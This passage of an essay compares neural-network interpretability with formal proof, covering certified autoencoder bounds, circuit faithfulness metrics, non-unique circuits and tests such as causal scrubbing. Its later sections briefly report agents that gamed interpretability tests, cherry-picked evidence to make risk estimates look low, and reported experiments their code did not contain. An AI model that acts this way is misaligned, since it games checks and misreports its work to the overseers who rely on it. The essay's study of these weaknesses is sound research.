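| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, sparse autoencoder | 0.49 (0.37) | 0.29 (0.18) | 0.20 (0.12) |

A score of 0.05 means only about 2 of the 20 features survived. The search may have missed worse points, so the true worst case could be lower than any of these figures.

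### A certified limit on the gap

Feature overlap can't show whether a replacement network is faithful. A useless one that always activated the same 20 features would score a perfect 1. Ladner and Althoff therefore bound the difference between the replacement network and the part of the model it stands in for. Let 𝓗 be the region around the vectors that the paraphrases produce at some layer. A sparse autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on 𝓗 if

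$$\|h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

and a transcoder is δ-equivalent if

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference in any single coordinate. A verifier proves an upper bound on the smallest δ that works, and an attack that searches for the largest difference gives a lower bound.

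For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier proved a typical δ of less than 1, about as much as the paraphrases change the model's own vectors. Both limits rise in later layers. The verifier's bounds may be loose, but the attacks also found larger errors in those layers, so the replacement networks do get worse.

Part of the problem is that developers normally train replacement networks on ordinary text without penalizing their worst errors on nearby inputs. Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer-6 sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the whole set of possible errors, which reduced the certified limit by about 90 percent. The retrained autoencoder also used an average of 13.9 features per input instead of 74.4, but it reconstructed the original sentences slightly less well.

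Even after this improvement, the median certified δ, the guaranteed limit on the error, was about 50. The box around a typical test sentence's paraphrases extends only about 0.7 from its centre in any coordinate, so the limit is about 70 times as large as the variation it is supposed to cover. This is too loose to support a detailed reading of the features. Only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features provably stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

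Ladner and Althoff think the lost features may be partly due to the model itself. The model changes its next-word prediction for 21 percent of minor paraphrases, and a faithful replacement network should have different features if the model's computation has changed. Their overlap figures don't show how much of the change comes from the model and how much from the replacement network.

They also certify only one layer at a time. They build each layer's box from the vectors of sampled paraphrases, because carrying a whole region of inputs through the model gives bounds that are too loose to be useful. To cover the full model, they would need to prove that each layer maps every point in its box into the next layer's box. Their boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6.

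Checking layers separately makes the method practical for larger models. A typical check on GPT-2 took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. The method also worked on a Llama 3.2 1B autoencoder with 131,072 features, more than five times as many as the GPT-2 autoencoder has. For minor paraphrases at Llama's first layer, the attack gave a median limit of 0.055 and the verifier gave 0.225. The gap between the two was larger in deeper layers.

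### Which parts could Lean check?

All these certificates depend on the verification software being correct. Ladner and Althoff used Lean to check the steps they had added to an existing verification method, but the verifier itself is a MATLAB program outside Lean. A mistake could also happen before verification starts, because developers usually export a trained model to another format for the verifier, and the exported version might handle padding or masked tokens differently. The certificate would then be correct for the exported version but might not hold for the model people run.

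*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by representing networks in Lean. A network becomes a graph of basic operations, such as matrix multiplication and ReLU, each with an exact mathematical definition. TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, train it, calculate bounds and state theorems about it. The shape of each table of numbers is part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers don't fit together. Users can interpret the graph with exact real numbers for a proof, or with the rounded 32-bit numbers that computers normally use. Rounding can invalidate guarantees proved with exact numbers, such as Somani's, which use exact fractions.

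Some of TorchLean's guarantees are theorems. George and colleagues prove that, for the graphs they support, backpropagation computes the correct derivatives if each operation's derivative rule is correct. They also prove that their specification of a fast attention method gives the same result as ordinary attention.

An outside program such as CROWN can search for bounds on a particular network and supply a certificate, which Lean then checks against the graph, so nobody has to trust the program itself. In the two-neuron example above, a certificate might consist of the split at 0 and the bounds on each half. Finding good bounds for a large network may take a long search, but checking them is mostly arithmetic.

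TorchLean can run networks on graphics processors for speed, but George and colleagues do not claim to have verified the code that does this. The proof also does not cover PyTorch, which most researchers use to train their models, or the libraries that supply bounds for some mathematical functions. A theorem about the graph applies to the running model only if these programs do what the graph specifies.

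TorchLean's main examples concern robustness, control and scientific computing, not circuits. But the joined network of Hadad and colleagues is also a graph of ordinary operations, so somebody could in principle state and check their guarantees in TorchLean. The result would be a Lean theorem about a circuit in a trained network, which is close to what a mathlib for interpretability would contain.

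### Agreement does not give a label its meaning

Even such a theorem would not show that a feature's label is right. The definition of δ-equivalence includes the model's vectors and the weights of the replacement network, but no labels. Swapping the labels "mold growth and health implications" and "copyright / licensing" on two of Gemma's features would not change any certified bound. Ladner and Althoff also warn that a faithful replacement network may have too few features to represent something dangerous, and so no label for it.

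Somani comes closest to checking a meaning, because his description of the circuit is a program. A solver can compare that program with the circuit because the prompt determines which quotation mark is open. To check "mold growth" the same way, researchers would first have to write a rule that decides which texts are about mold growth, and specify the texts on which the feature should follow that rule.

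## Where does the comparison with mathematical proof fail?

Researchers can prove that a small network reaches a certain accuracy, or that a circuit stays close to a model over a region of inputs. Even these results differ from the theorems in mathlib in five ways. From the easiest for better tools to remove to the hardest, they are:

1. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and depends on how researchers measure it.
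2. Approximations can lose accuracy when researchers combine them.
3. A result concerns one set of weights and one declared domain.
4. Several explanations can fit the same behaviour.
5. The labels on features have no formal meaning.

Finding good circuits is also computationally hard, but this is a separate obstacle, and mathematics has a similar one.

### The score depends on the test

Lean's kernel accepts or rejects a proof, whereas a circuit gets a score. The most studied example is the GPT-2 circuit that Wang and colleagues (2023) described for indirect object identification. In "When Ana and Petr left the office, Petr gave the keys to", the next word should be "Ana". The model assigns a number to every possible next word, and researchers measure how much higher the number is for the right name than for the wrong one. They then replace the values outside the circuit and calculate what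 percentage of that difference remains. A score of 100 percent means the difference is the same as in the full model, and a negative score means the wrong name now has the higher number.

The circuit scored 87 percent in its original test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed details of the test and got scores above 100 percent and below 0. They varied, among other things:

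- whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along particular connections
- whether the replacement is an average over many prompts or a value from one other prompt
- whether the circuit includes its components at every position in the text or only at specified positions

They also reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

A circuit's score even depends on whether you average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model leads by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit leads by 3 and 1. If you average the leads first, the circuit recovers 4/4.5, or 89 percent. If you calculate the percentages first, you get 75 and 200 percent, which average 138 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first when they scored their circuit, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gives it substantially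 higher scores.

The test can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are x's. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing this connection's value with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection doesn't belong in the circuit under that test, but it does belong if the test replaces the value with zero, because the position is then lost. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work with connections, then compared all three with the circuit that was correct for the kind of replacement each method used. Every method recovered it perfectly.

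The worse of two circuits can also have the better faithfulness score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four search methods had found for four tasks. They measured faithfulness on one set of prompts by how closely each circuit's probabilities matched the model's. On new prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the model's answer or, in one task, a correct answer. The circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method.

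Geng and colleagues also made random edits to known circuits. In one task, the model completes a range of years with a later year. Faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4 percent of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4 percent when they were zeros. The 53.4 percent is partly due to a mismatch, because the count on new prompts always used values from other prompts. But the mismatch can't explain the errors that occurred when both tests used the same kind of replacement. Geng and colleagues think the replaced values disturb the circuit's own computation. They selected 100 persistent errors and reversed 96 of them by restoring some of the model's original values.

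A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that the model relies on the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, but other components may compensate for its removal. The paper therefore also measures how much damage replacing the circuit itself does.

The best reply is to make the test part of the claim. "On these 500 prompts, the circuit's lead is within 0.1 of the model's when all other components have their average values" is either true or false. Hadad and colleagues proved claims of this form for whole regions of inputs. The scores are also informative despite their sensitivity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit ranked at the top. Software could reject claims that don't fully describe their tests, and run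 several standard tests on the rest. That would remove most of this difference, though people would still have to decide which tests matter for their purpose.

### Small errors can grow

If one theorem shows that A implies B and another that B implies C, then A implies C. A proof can chain together thousands of such steps without becoming less certain.

Approximations don't combine this way. Suppose a model has 12 layers, and researchers build a replacement network for each one. Each replacement adds an error of at most 0.01, and each layer can multiply the error in its input by up to 1.5. After one layer the error is at most 0.01, and after two it is at most 1.5 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.025. After all 12, the limit is

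$$0.01\,(1 + 1.5 + 1.5^2 + \dots + 1.5^{11}) = 0.01 \times \frac{1.5^{12} - 1}{1.5 - 1} \approx 2.57$$

The first layer's error accounts for about a third of this, because 11 later layers can magnify it. If the right answer leads by 2 on the same scale, researchers can't use the replacement networks to guarantee which answer the model will choose, even though each is accurate to 0.01.

The limit depends mostly on how much each layer magnifies errors:

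| Largest magnification per layer | Limit on the error after 12 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 2.57 |
| 2 | 40.95 |

The typical error may be far smaller than the worst case. One reason is that errors with different signs partly cancel. If the 12 errors in the example had independent random signs but every layer still multiplied them by 1.5, their typical total would be about 1.16, roughly half the limit. The direction of an error can matter more, because a layer might stretch one particular combination of values by 1.5 and leave most others the same size or shrink them. If the signs were random and the layers didn't magnify typical errors, the total would usually be around 0.035.

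Measurements support this reply. In the network that finds the largest number, the noise was far smaller than the limit that Gross and colleagues could guarantee with little compute. Knowing the typical error may be enough to predict average performance, but an attacker can search for inputs on which the errors reinforce each other.

Better verifiers could tighten the limits, and developers could train models whose layers magnify errors less. Reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1 lowers the limit in the example by about 95 percent. Retraining the replacement networks also helps, as Ladner and Althoff found. Tools can shrink this difference a lot, but some of the noise in a network may have no short explanation, in which case a tight guarantee will remain hard to obtain.

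### One network and one set of inputs

The theorem `add_swap` covers all natural numbers and will always be true, though its code may need repairs when Lean changes. A claim about a trained network is just as permanent if it specifies the exact weights and inputs. But developers soon release another model, and people want to know about that one, which the claim doesn't cover.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a distinction from philosophy of science between general laws and coincidences. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a general law. If every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald, that would be a coincidence, and you couldn't use it to predict anything about the next year's board. They count an appeal to general laws among the qualities of a good explanation, and find that current interpretability methods often neglect it.

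Even networks trained on the same task can differ, as Wu and colleagues found with their shuffle networks. Much of the evidence about circuits in language models also comes from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) still used it for the main experiments because it was the only model all the earlier search methods supported.

Results about different inputs can also be hard to combine. In mathematics, a proof for even numbers and another for odd numbers together cover every whole number. Chen and colleagues found something different when they split the name task by the order of the names. Prompts in one half begin like "When Ana and Petr" and those in the other like "When Petr and Ana", with "Ana" as the answer in both.

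They had found three connections that got 86.7 percent of the whole task right by themselves. Removing these three from the circuits they had already found reduced average accuracy to 52.3 percent, which is close to guessing. When they searched again with the three connections excluded from the start, they found no circuit that got more than 80 percent of the whole task right, but they did find a good circuit for each half separately. One could still write a rule that chooses between the two circuits based on the order, but it would need a way to recognize the order, which neither circuit has to provide.

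The best reply is that the methods can be more general than the results. Wu and colleagues needed only one verifier for all their networks, though they had to run it on each one. A theorem about every transformer with a certain architecture would not have to be proved again for each model. With better tools, rechecking all earlier claims on a new model could become a routine part of releasing it, though the tools could not prevent some of those claims from failing.

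### Several explanations can fit

According to Chen and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) formally examined whether a network's behaviour has a unique mechanistic explanation, using simple models and tasks. Chen and colleagues studied the same question in pretrained language models. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could do the name task when every other connection was set to zero. They then searched again, with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections.

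Both circuits got every answer right. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1 percent of the connections in either circuit. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1 to 11 percent, and every circuit scored above 90 percent.

Redundancy explains some of this freedom. Suppose 20 components each add 1 to the right answer's lead, and the task requires a lead of 5. Any five components are enough, so there are 15,504 adequate circuits of that size, and the 20 components can be split into four that don't overlap. Chen and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for models in which the effects of components add up roughly linearly.

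The evidence that the circuits have no common core is weaker. Chen and colleagues consider the 4.1 percent overlap close to chance, but the two circuits share 96 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and two random sets of the same sizes would share only about 46. When they ran the search 20 times, all 20 circuits shared 11 connections, whereas 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly share none. An overlap of 11 connections was also enough to get over 90 percent of the answers right.

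They object that none of the three central connections is indispensable, since removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher. But removing any two reduces it to about 31 percent, so the model depends on them as a group. The experiments give good evidence that the long list of connections in a circuit isn't unique, but they don't rule out a small shared mechanism.

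Researchers who agree on a circuit may still describe it differently. For example, suppose a network computes whether two bits differ. One neuron is active if at least one bit is 1, another is active if both are, and the output is on when only the first neuron is active. You could say the network detects a 1 and then excludes the case of two 1s. You could also treat the first neuron's inactivity as a signal that both bits are 0, and say the network detects the two ways the bits can be equal. No patching experiment could distinguish these descriptions, because they differ only in which state of the first neuron counts as the signal.

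These two descriptions are logically equivalent, so the choice hardly matters. Wu and colleagues resolved a more serious conflict between rival explanations of the shuffle networks, so further evidence can settle some disagreements. But formal criteria don't always help. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a circuit can pass Wang and colleagues' tests for being faithful, complete and minimal, and still contain a smaller circuit that passes all three.

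Stricter requirements also narrow the choice of circuits. Chen and colleagues used a method called Edge Pruning to search for circuits on the name task. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4 percent. When they had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words, the lowest overlap was 34 percent.

The main reply is that a circuit can be useful without being unique. Mathematicians are happy to have several proofs of one theorem. Similarly, two circuits can each be enough for a task, and either might help someone predict the model's answers. Chen and colleagues still consider circuits meaningful and causally relevant, but they think researchers should stop presenting one as *the* mechanism behind a task.

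This reply works better for prediction than for control. If somebody disables a circuit to prevent dangerous behaviour, another circuit might still produce it. To rule that out, they would need to find a set of components that includes at least one from every circuit capable of the behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call such a set a necessary circuit and prove that finding a small one is intractable in general.

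Tools could list more of the alternatives, but they can't make a network have only one adequate circuit. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by making weaker claims.

### Labels have no formal meaning

In mathematics, someone who knows the subject can read a short formal statement and judge whether it matches the informal one, as experts did for the Riemann Hypothesis. They can do this because the terms have definitions that cover every case.

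Suppose somebody reports that a feature represents deception. As with the "mold growth" label, you would first need a rule for which texts involve deception. People disagree about whether to count white lies, bluffs in poker, a villain's lies in a novel, or misleading statements that are literally true, and no proof could settle those disagreements.

"Represents" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the feature is active when a text describes deception, or when the model is about to deceive its user. Someone monitoring the model for dishonesty cares about the second meaning. But feature labels usually come from an automatic summary of the texts that activate the feature, and such a summary is better evidence for the first.

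Adolfi and colleagues show how to turn part of a label into a checkable claim. They define a "gnostic neuron" by two sets of inputs, X and Y, and a threshold t. The neuron's activation must be at least t for every input in X and below t for every input in Y:

$$A(x) \ge t \;\text{ for all } x \in X, \qquad A(y) < t \;\text{ for all } y \in Y$$

For a deception feature, X might contain 1,000 texts with a lie and Y 1,000 texts without one. A computer can check the condition quickly by running the network on each text. Adolfi and colleagues add that one could also require the neuron to affect the model's behaviour, and that finding such neurons would remain tractable.

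The computer would then have verified that the feature separates these 2,000 texts, but other labels might fit equally well. If every text in X contained the word "secretly" and no text in Y did, a detector for that word would pass too. Adding honest texts with "secretly" to Y would rule out this label, but a finite list can't rule out every alternative. A sceptic who would have sorted the texts differently could also reject the condition.

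Many useful labels don't have this problem. "The previous token was Marta" has an exact rule, and so does the choice of closing quotation mark in Somani's task. For vaguer concepts such as deception, researchers could agree on a public collection of texts and claim only that a feature matches it. That claim could be checked, but it would be weaker than the word "deception" suggests.

AI systems could help by sorting texts and looking for counterexamples to a proposed label. But they would need a standard for what counts as deception, and people would have to decide whether that standard matched their concern. Mathematicians make the same kind of judgement when they formalize a concept, but they usually start with a precise definition. This difference is therefore the hardest of the five for tools to remove.

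### How hard is it to find a circuit?

A network with 50 neurons has 2⁵⁰ possible circuits, or about a quadrillion. Testing a million circuits a second would take about 36 years. Adolfi and colleagues asked whether cleverer methods could avoid such a search. They studied MLPs, treating each neuron as a component, and proved how hard various versions of the problem are:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
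| Find a circuit of at most a given size that matches the network on one input | NP-complete |
| Find one that matches the network on every possible input | Complete for a class that computer scientists believe is harder still |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit for one input | Fast |
| Find neurons that separate two given sets of inputs | Fast |

If an NP-complete problem had a method fast in every case, so would a huge number of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither does accepting a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

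A quasi-minimal circuit is easier to find because only one of its neurons has to be essential. A simple method is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. Putting the last neuron back gives a circuit that works and in which that neuron is essential. This takes at most 50 tests on a network with 50 neurons, but the circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need.

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automatic circuit discovery. ACDC, a popular method from 2023, removes one component at a time if the effect on behaviour is small. Because it is fast, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can look ideal on the inputs researchers tested but still be too large or fail on other inputs.

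Worst-case hardness means that no method is likely to be fast and correct for every network, but some networks may still be easy. Neural-network verification is also NP-hard, yet verifiers often succeed. Because the one-input problem is NP-complete, researchers can translate it into a logic problem and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. They conclude that researchers should look for easier questions whose answers are still useful.

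The difficulty of finding circuits doesn't set interpretability apart from mathematics either. No program can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, but provers still find many proofs, and Lean can check each one. Similarly, anyone can check a circuit for a single input by running the circuit and the network once each.

A few runs can't confirm a claim about every possible input, and computer scientists don't expect every true claim of this kind to have a short proof. If the claim is limited to a small declared domain, a computer can test every input in it, but the result then covers only those inputs.

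## What kinds of test could take the place of a proof checker?

Nobody can yet write proofs for most claims about large networks, so researchers run experiments and calculate scores instead. Four methods are candidates for the job that Lean's kernel does in mathematics: causal abstraction, causal scrubbing, heuristic arguments and automated label scoring. Each rules out some wrong explanations but not others. This weakness matters more once AI agents write the explanations, because an agent can try thousands until one passes.

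### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction treats an explanation as an algorithm and links each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three digits x, y and z. The proposed algorithm computes x + y, which the network is supposed to store at some location L, and then adds z.

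To test this, run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the value at L. Then run it on 1, 2, 3, but overwrite L with the saved value. If the explanation is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the sum of either input. If L holds something else, the output will usually be different:

| What L holds | Output in this case | Share of all swaps that match the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 100% |
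| Only x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 10% |
| The final sum | 15 | 10% |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6.7% |

The last column is the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's}}{\text{swaps tested}}$$

Wrong explanations score above zero because they sometimes predict correctly by luck. If L holds only x, for example, the output still matches the prediction whenever the two inputs have the same y, which happens one time in ten. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that if both runs always use the same input, IIA is the network's ordinary task accuracy.

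The 1,000 possible inputs make a million pairs, few enough for a computer to try them all. A score of 100 percent would then prove that changing L always has the same effect as changing x + y in the algorithm. This is stronger evidence than showing that a separate program can be trained to read x + y from L, because the network might contain that information without using it.

Researchers can test only a sample of the possible swaps in a language model, and the score is usually below 100 percent. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to GPT-2 small adding three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, it measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for rival algorithms in which the model has already added two of the numbers or all three.

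### When the map does the computing

A language model rarely keeps a variable like x + y in a separate set of neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, which transforms the vector at some layer into new coordinates. They swap a few of these coordinates and then reverse the transformation. The map is usually a rotation or something similar, because researchers assume that networks represent variables linearly.

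Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped that restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some map matches the two perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different vectors at every layer, and that some vector at each layer leads to each possible output. Roughly, the map can then identify the inputs from their vectors, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce a vector that makes the network give that answer.

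The proof shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used the name task from the previous section, in which a model has to work out who receives something. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100 percent. These models had learned nothing, so the score must have come from the map.

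The researchers measured IIA on test examples not used to train the map, so testing on new examples of the same kind doesn't catch the problem. A better safeguard is to repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights and distrust any method that succeeds there. In the largest model they tested, linear maps scored almost perfectly only after the model had finished training.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes maps that link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one task, a linear map more flexible than a rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Allowing only rotations doesn't solve this, because they failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

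### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary patching experiment replaces a value with one that should change the model's behaviour. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, mostly uses replacements that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the explanation is right.

If an attention head carries only the identity of the previous token, its output at "Kovac" in "Marta Kovac opened the letter. Then Marta" should be interchangeable with its output at "Silva" in "Marta Silva sold the car", since "Marta" comes just before both. To test an explanation that includes this claim, the researcher makes replacements like this throughout the circuit, and replaces everything that is irrelevant under the explanation with values from random texts. If the explanation is right, the model should still predict "Kovac" after the second "Marta".

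The score compares the model's average prediction loss in three conditions: normally, after these replacements (scrubbed), and after replacing everything at random:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

If the loss is 4.0 at random, 2.2 after scrubbing and 2.0 normally, the explanation recovers 1.8 of the 2.0 gap between random and normal loss, or 90 percent. A high score shows that the details the explanation ignores make little difference to average performance.

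A perfect score on a replacement test doesn't show that an explanation correctly describes what the network calculates. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example from Scheurer and colleagues in which a network computes 1/x for a positive number x, but the proposed explanation is that it stores x itself. Two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so every replacement permitted under this explanation leaves the stored value unchanged, and the wrong explanation gets a perfect score. It also gets a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because swapping 1/x between two inputs has the same effect as swapping x.

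The mistake could matter to someone who wanted to edit the network. Doubling the stored number would halve x instead of doubling it.

### Checking the steps as well as the output

Palumbo and colleagues propose axioms that any valid explanation should satisfy. They treat the explanation as a program whose steps correspond to successive parts of the network. One set of functions translates the network's vectors into the explanation's terms, and another set translates back. There are four main axioms:

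| | Does the explanation predict the internal state? | Does the network's answer stay the same if the explanation replaces that part? |
|---|---|---|
| All steps up to a given point | Axiom 1 | Axiom 3 |
| One step at a time | Axiom 2 | Axiom 4 |

Each has to hold for all but a share ε of inputs. If α translates the network's state after part i, then Axiom 1 says:

$$\Pr\bigl[\alpha(\text{network's state after part } i) = \text{explanation's state after step } i\bigr] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

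Axioms 1 and 3 are needed because the errors of single steps can add up, as they do with replacement networks.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer that reads logical formulas such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)". The model has to decide whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. With five variables there are 32 choices. In their explanation, the first layer collects the two terms in each bracket. In the second layer, 34 neurons each respond to formulas that certain choices make true, and the model answers yes if any of them is active.

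They compared two descriptions of the neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of choices and is active if any of them works. The other uses decision trees, in which some choices can make a neuron less active.

| Description | Wrong about the neurons' states | Changes the model's answer when substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

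These figures are upper confidence limits. A test based only on the model's answers, such as causal scrubbing or IIA, would rank the simple lists higher, although they are much worse descriptions of what happens inside the model.

The results also depend on the translation functions. The researchers counted a neuron as active if its value was at least 0.5, but set every active neuron to 2 when turning the explanation's states back into neuron values. Without this boost, substitution changed the answer on 13.5 percent of formulas for the lists and 24.9 percent for the trees.

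The axioms also don't limit how complicated a translation can be. The wrong explanation of the network that computes 1/x passes if the translation is allowed to calculate 1/x itself, but fails if translations must be linear. Palumbo and colleagues say their axioms are necessary but may not be sufficient.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, wants to use heuristic arguments where proof isn't feasible. A heuristic argument gives a best estimate of some quantity, and anyone can revise the estimate by pointing out something the argument left out. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until somebody finds a connection between them.

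Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer only when two features are both active. One is active on 1 input in 1,000 and the other on 1 in 2,000. If they are independent, the chance of a dangerous answer is

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{2000} = \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000}$$

A proof based only on the two frequencies could at best narrow the chance to between 0 and 1 in 2,000. Testing the model on random inputs would typically take millions of runs to produce even one dangerous answer. The heuristic estimate is immediate, but it may be badly wrong. If somebody discovers that the same phrase activates both features, the estimate could rise a thousandfold, to 1 in 2,000.

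This approach suits the problem faced by Gross and colleagues, who could not prove that the small errors in their networks cancelled. With a heuristic argument, researchers would assume that the errors are unrelated, and therefore mostly cancel, until someone finds a pattern in them.

Its weakness is that people choose which connections to report. If one connection raises the estimate and another lowers it, reporting only the second makes the model look safer than it is. An agent that gets credit for low estimates would have a reason to do this.

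In February 2025, Neyman published a conjecture about what a checker for such arguments could do. It concerns reversible circuits, each of which permutes the strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each of these inputs has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so we'd expect about 2ⁿ such cases, or about a million when n = 20. It would be extremely unlikely for a circuit to have no such cases unless something about its structure explained it.

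The conjecture is that every circuit with no such cases has a fairly short explanation that a fast program would accept. The same program would have to reject at least 99 percent of random circuits, whatever explanation came with them. Acceptance would not prove that a circuit has no such cases, so this checker would be weaker than Lean's kernel. But it could accept explanations for facts that have no short proof.

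The practical results are modest so far. In a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton used two types of method to estimate how often small language models produce very rare outputs. One type extrapolates from the model's internal values and is closer to a heuristic argument. The other searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for that search. Both beat plain random sampling, but the search methods did better. In January 2026, the centre released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, for researchers to try to explain.

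### Automated label scoring

The other three methods don't directly test a feature's label. In automated scoring, a language model uses the label to predict how active the feature will be at each token of some text. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI used this procedure in the 2023 project whose labels Gross found hard to trust.

A high score shows that the label predicts activations on the texts in the test, so the choice of texts matters. Suppose a feature is active whenever the previous token is "Marta", and its label is "surnames". The test uses ten texts of ten tokens each, chosen because they activate the feature, and each contains "Marta" followed by a surname. The label predicts the activation correctly on all 100 tokens, and the correlation is 1.

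If we add ten texts in which the surname follows "Elena", the label wrongly predicts activity at ten more tokens, and the correlation falls to 0.69. Scoring the label only on texts where the feature was active would never reveal this mistake.

Even a label that predicts a feature's activations perfectly doesn't show what the feature does. The feature might have no effect on the model's output, or an effect the label doesn't mention. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) examined OpenAI's highest-scoring labels and found many errors and little evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels suggested.

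### What happens when agents search against a test

Suppose AI agents propose 10,000 explanations, of which 1 percent are right. A test accepts all 100 right ones and 1 percent of the 9,900 wrong ones, or 99. About half of the accepted explanations are then wrong, even though the test judges 99 percent of all the explanations correctly.

In general, if a share p of the attempts is right, and the test accepts every right attempt and a share f of the wrong ones, then

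$$\text{share of accepted explanations that are wrong} = \frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}$$

| Attempts that are right | Wrong among those accepted, if f = 1% | Wrong among those accepted, if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 90.9% | 50.0% |

The harder a question is, the fewer attempts are right, and the less likely a passing explanation is to be right. If the agent can't reach a right explanation, more attempts only raise the chance that a false one passes. For example, when all 300 of an agent's independent attempts are false, a test that wrongly accepts 1 percent of false explanations has a 95 percent chance of accepting at least one. By contrast, the same persistence helps a prover whose proofs Lean checks.

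The calculation assumes that f stays the same, but an agent that sees its score can learn which kinds of mistake the test misses. The maps that Sutter and colleagues trained got a perfect score even on a network that had learned nothing, through ordinary training with no intention to deceive. Agents can also avoid the test altogether, as in Tan's examples of agents that reported experiments their code did not contain.

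### Defences

Some wrong explanations pass by luck, because the sample of inputs happened to suit them. Statistics can control this cheaply. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to state in advance which inputs and interventions a score is about, and then calculates a confidence interval for the score. If they try K candidates and report the best, the intervals have to be wider. To know each candidate's score to within 1 percentage point, with 95 percent confidence that no interval is wrong, the number of runs per candidate is

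$$n = \frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2}$$

This comes to about 18,400 runs for one candidate explanation, 41,500 per candidate for 100 candidates, and 64,500 per candidate for 10,000. Testing 10,000 candidates instead of one therefore takes only about 3.5 times as many runs per candidate.

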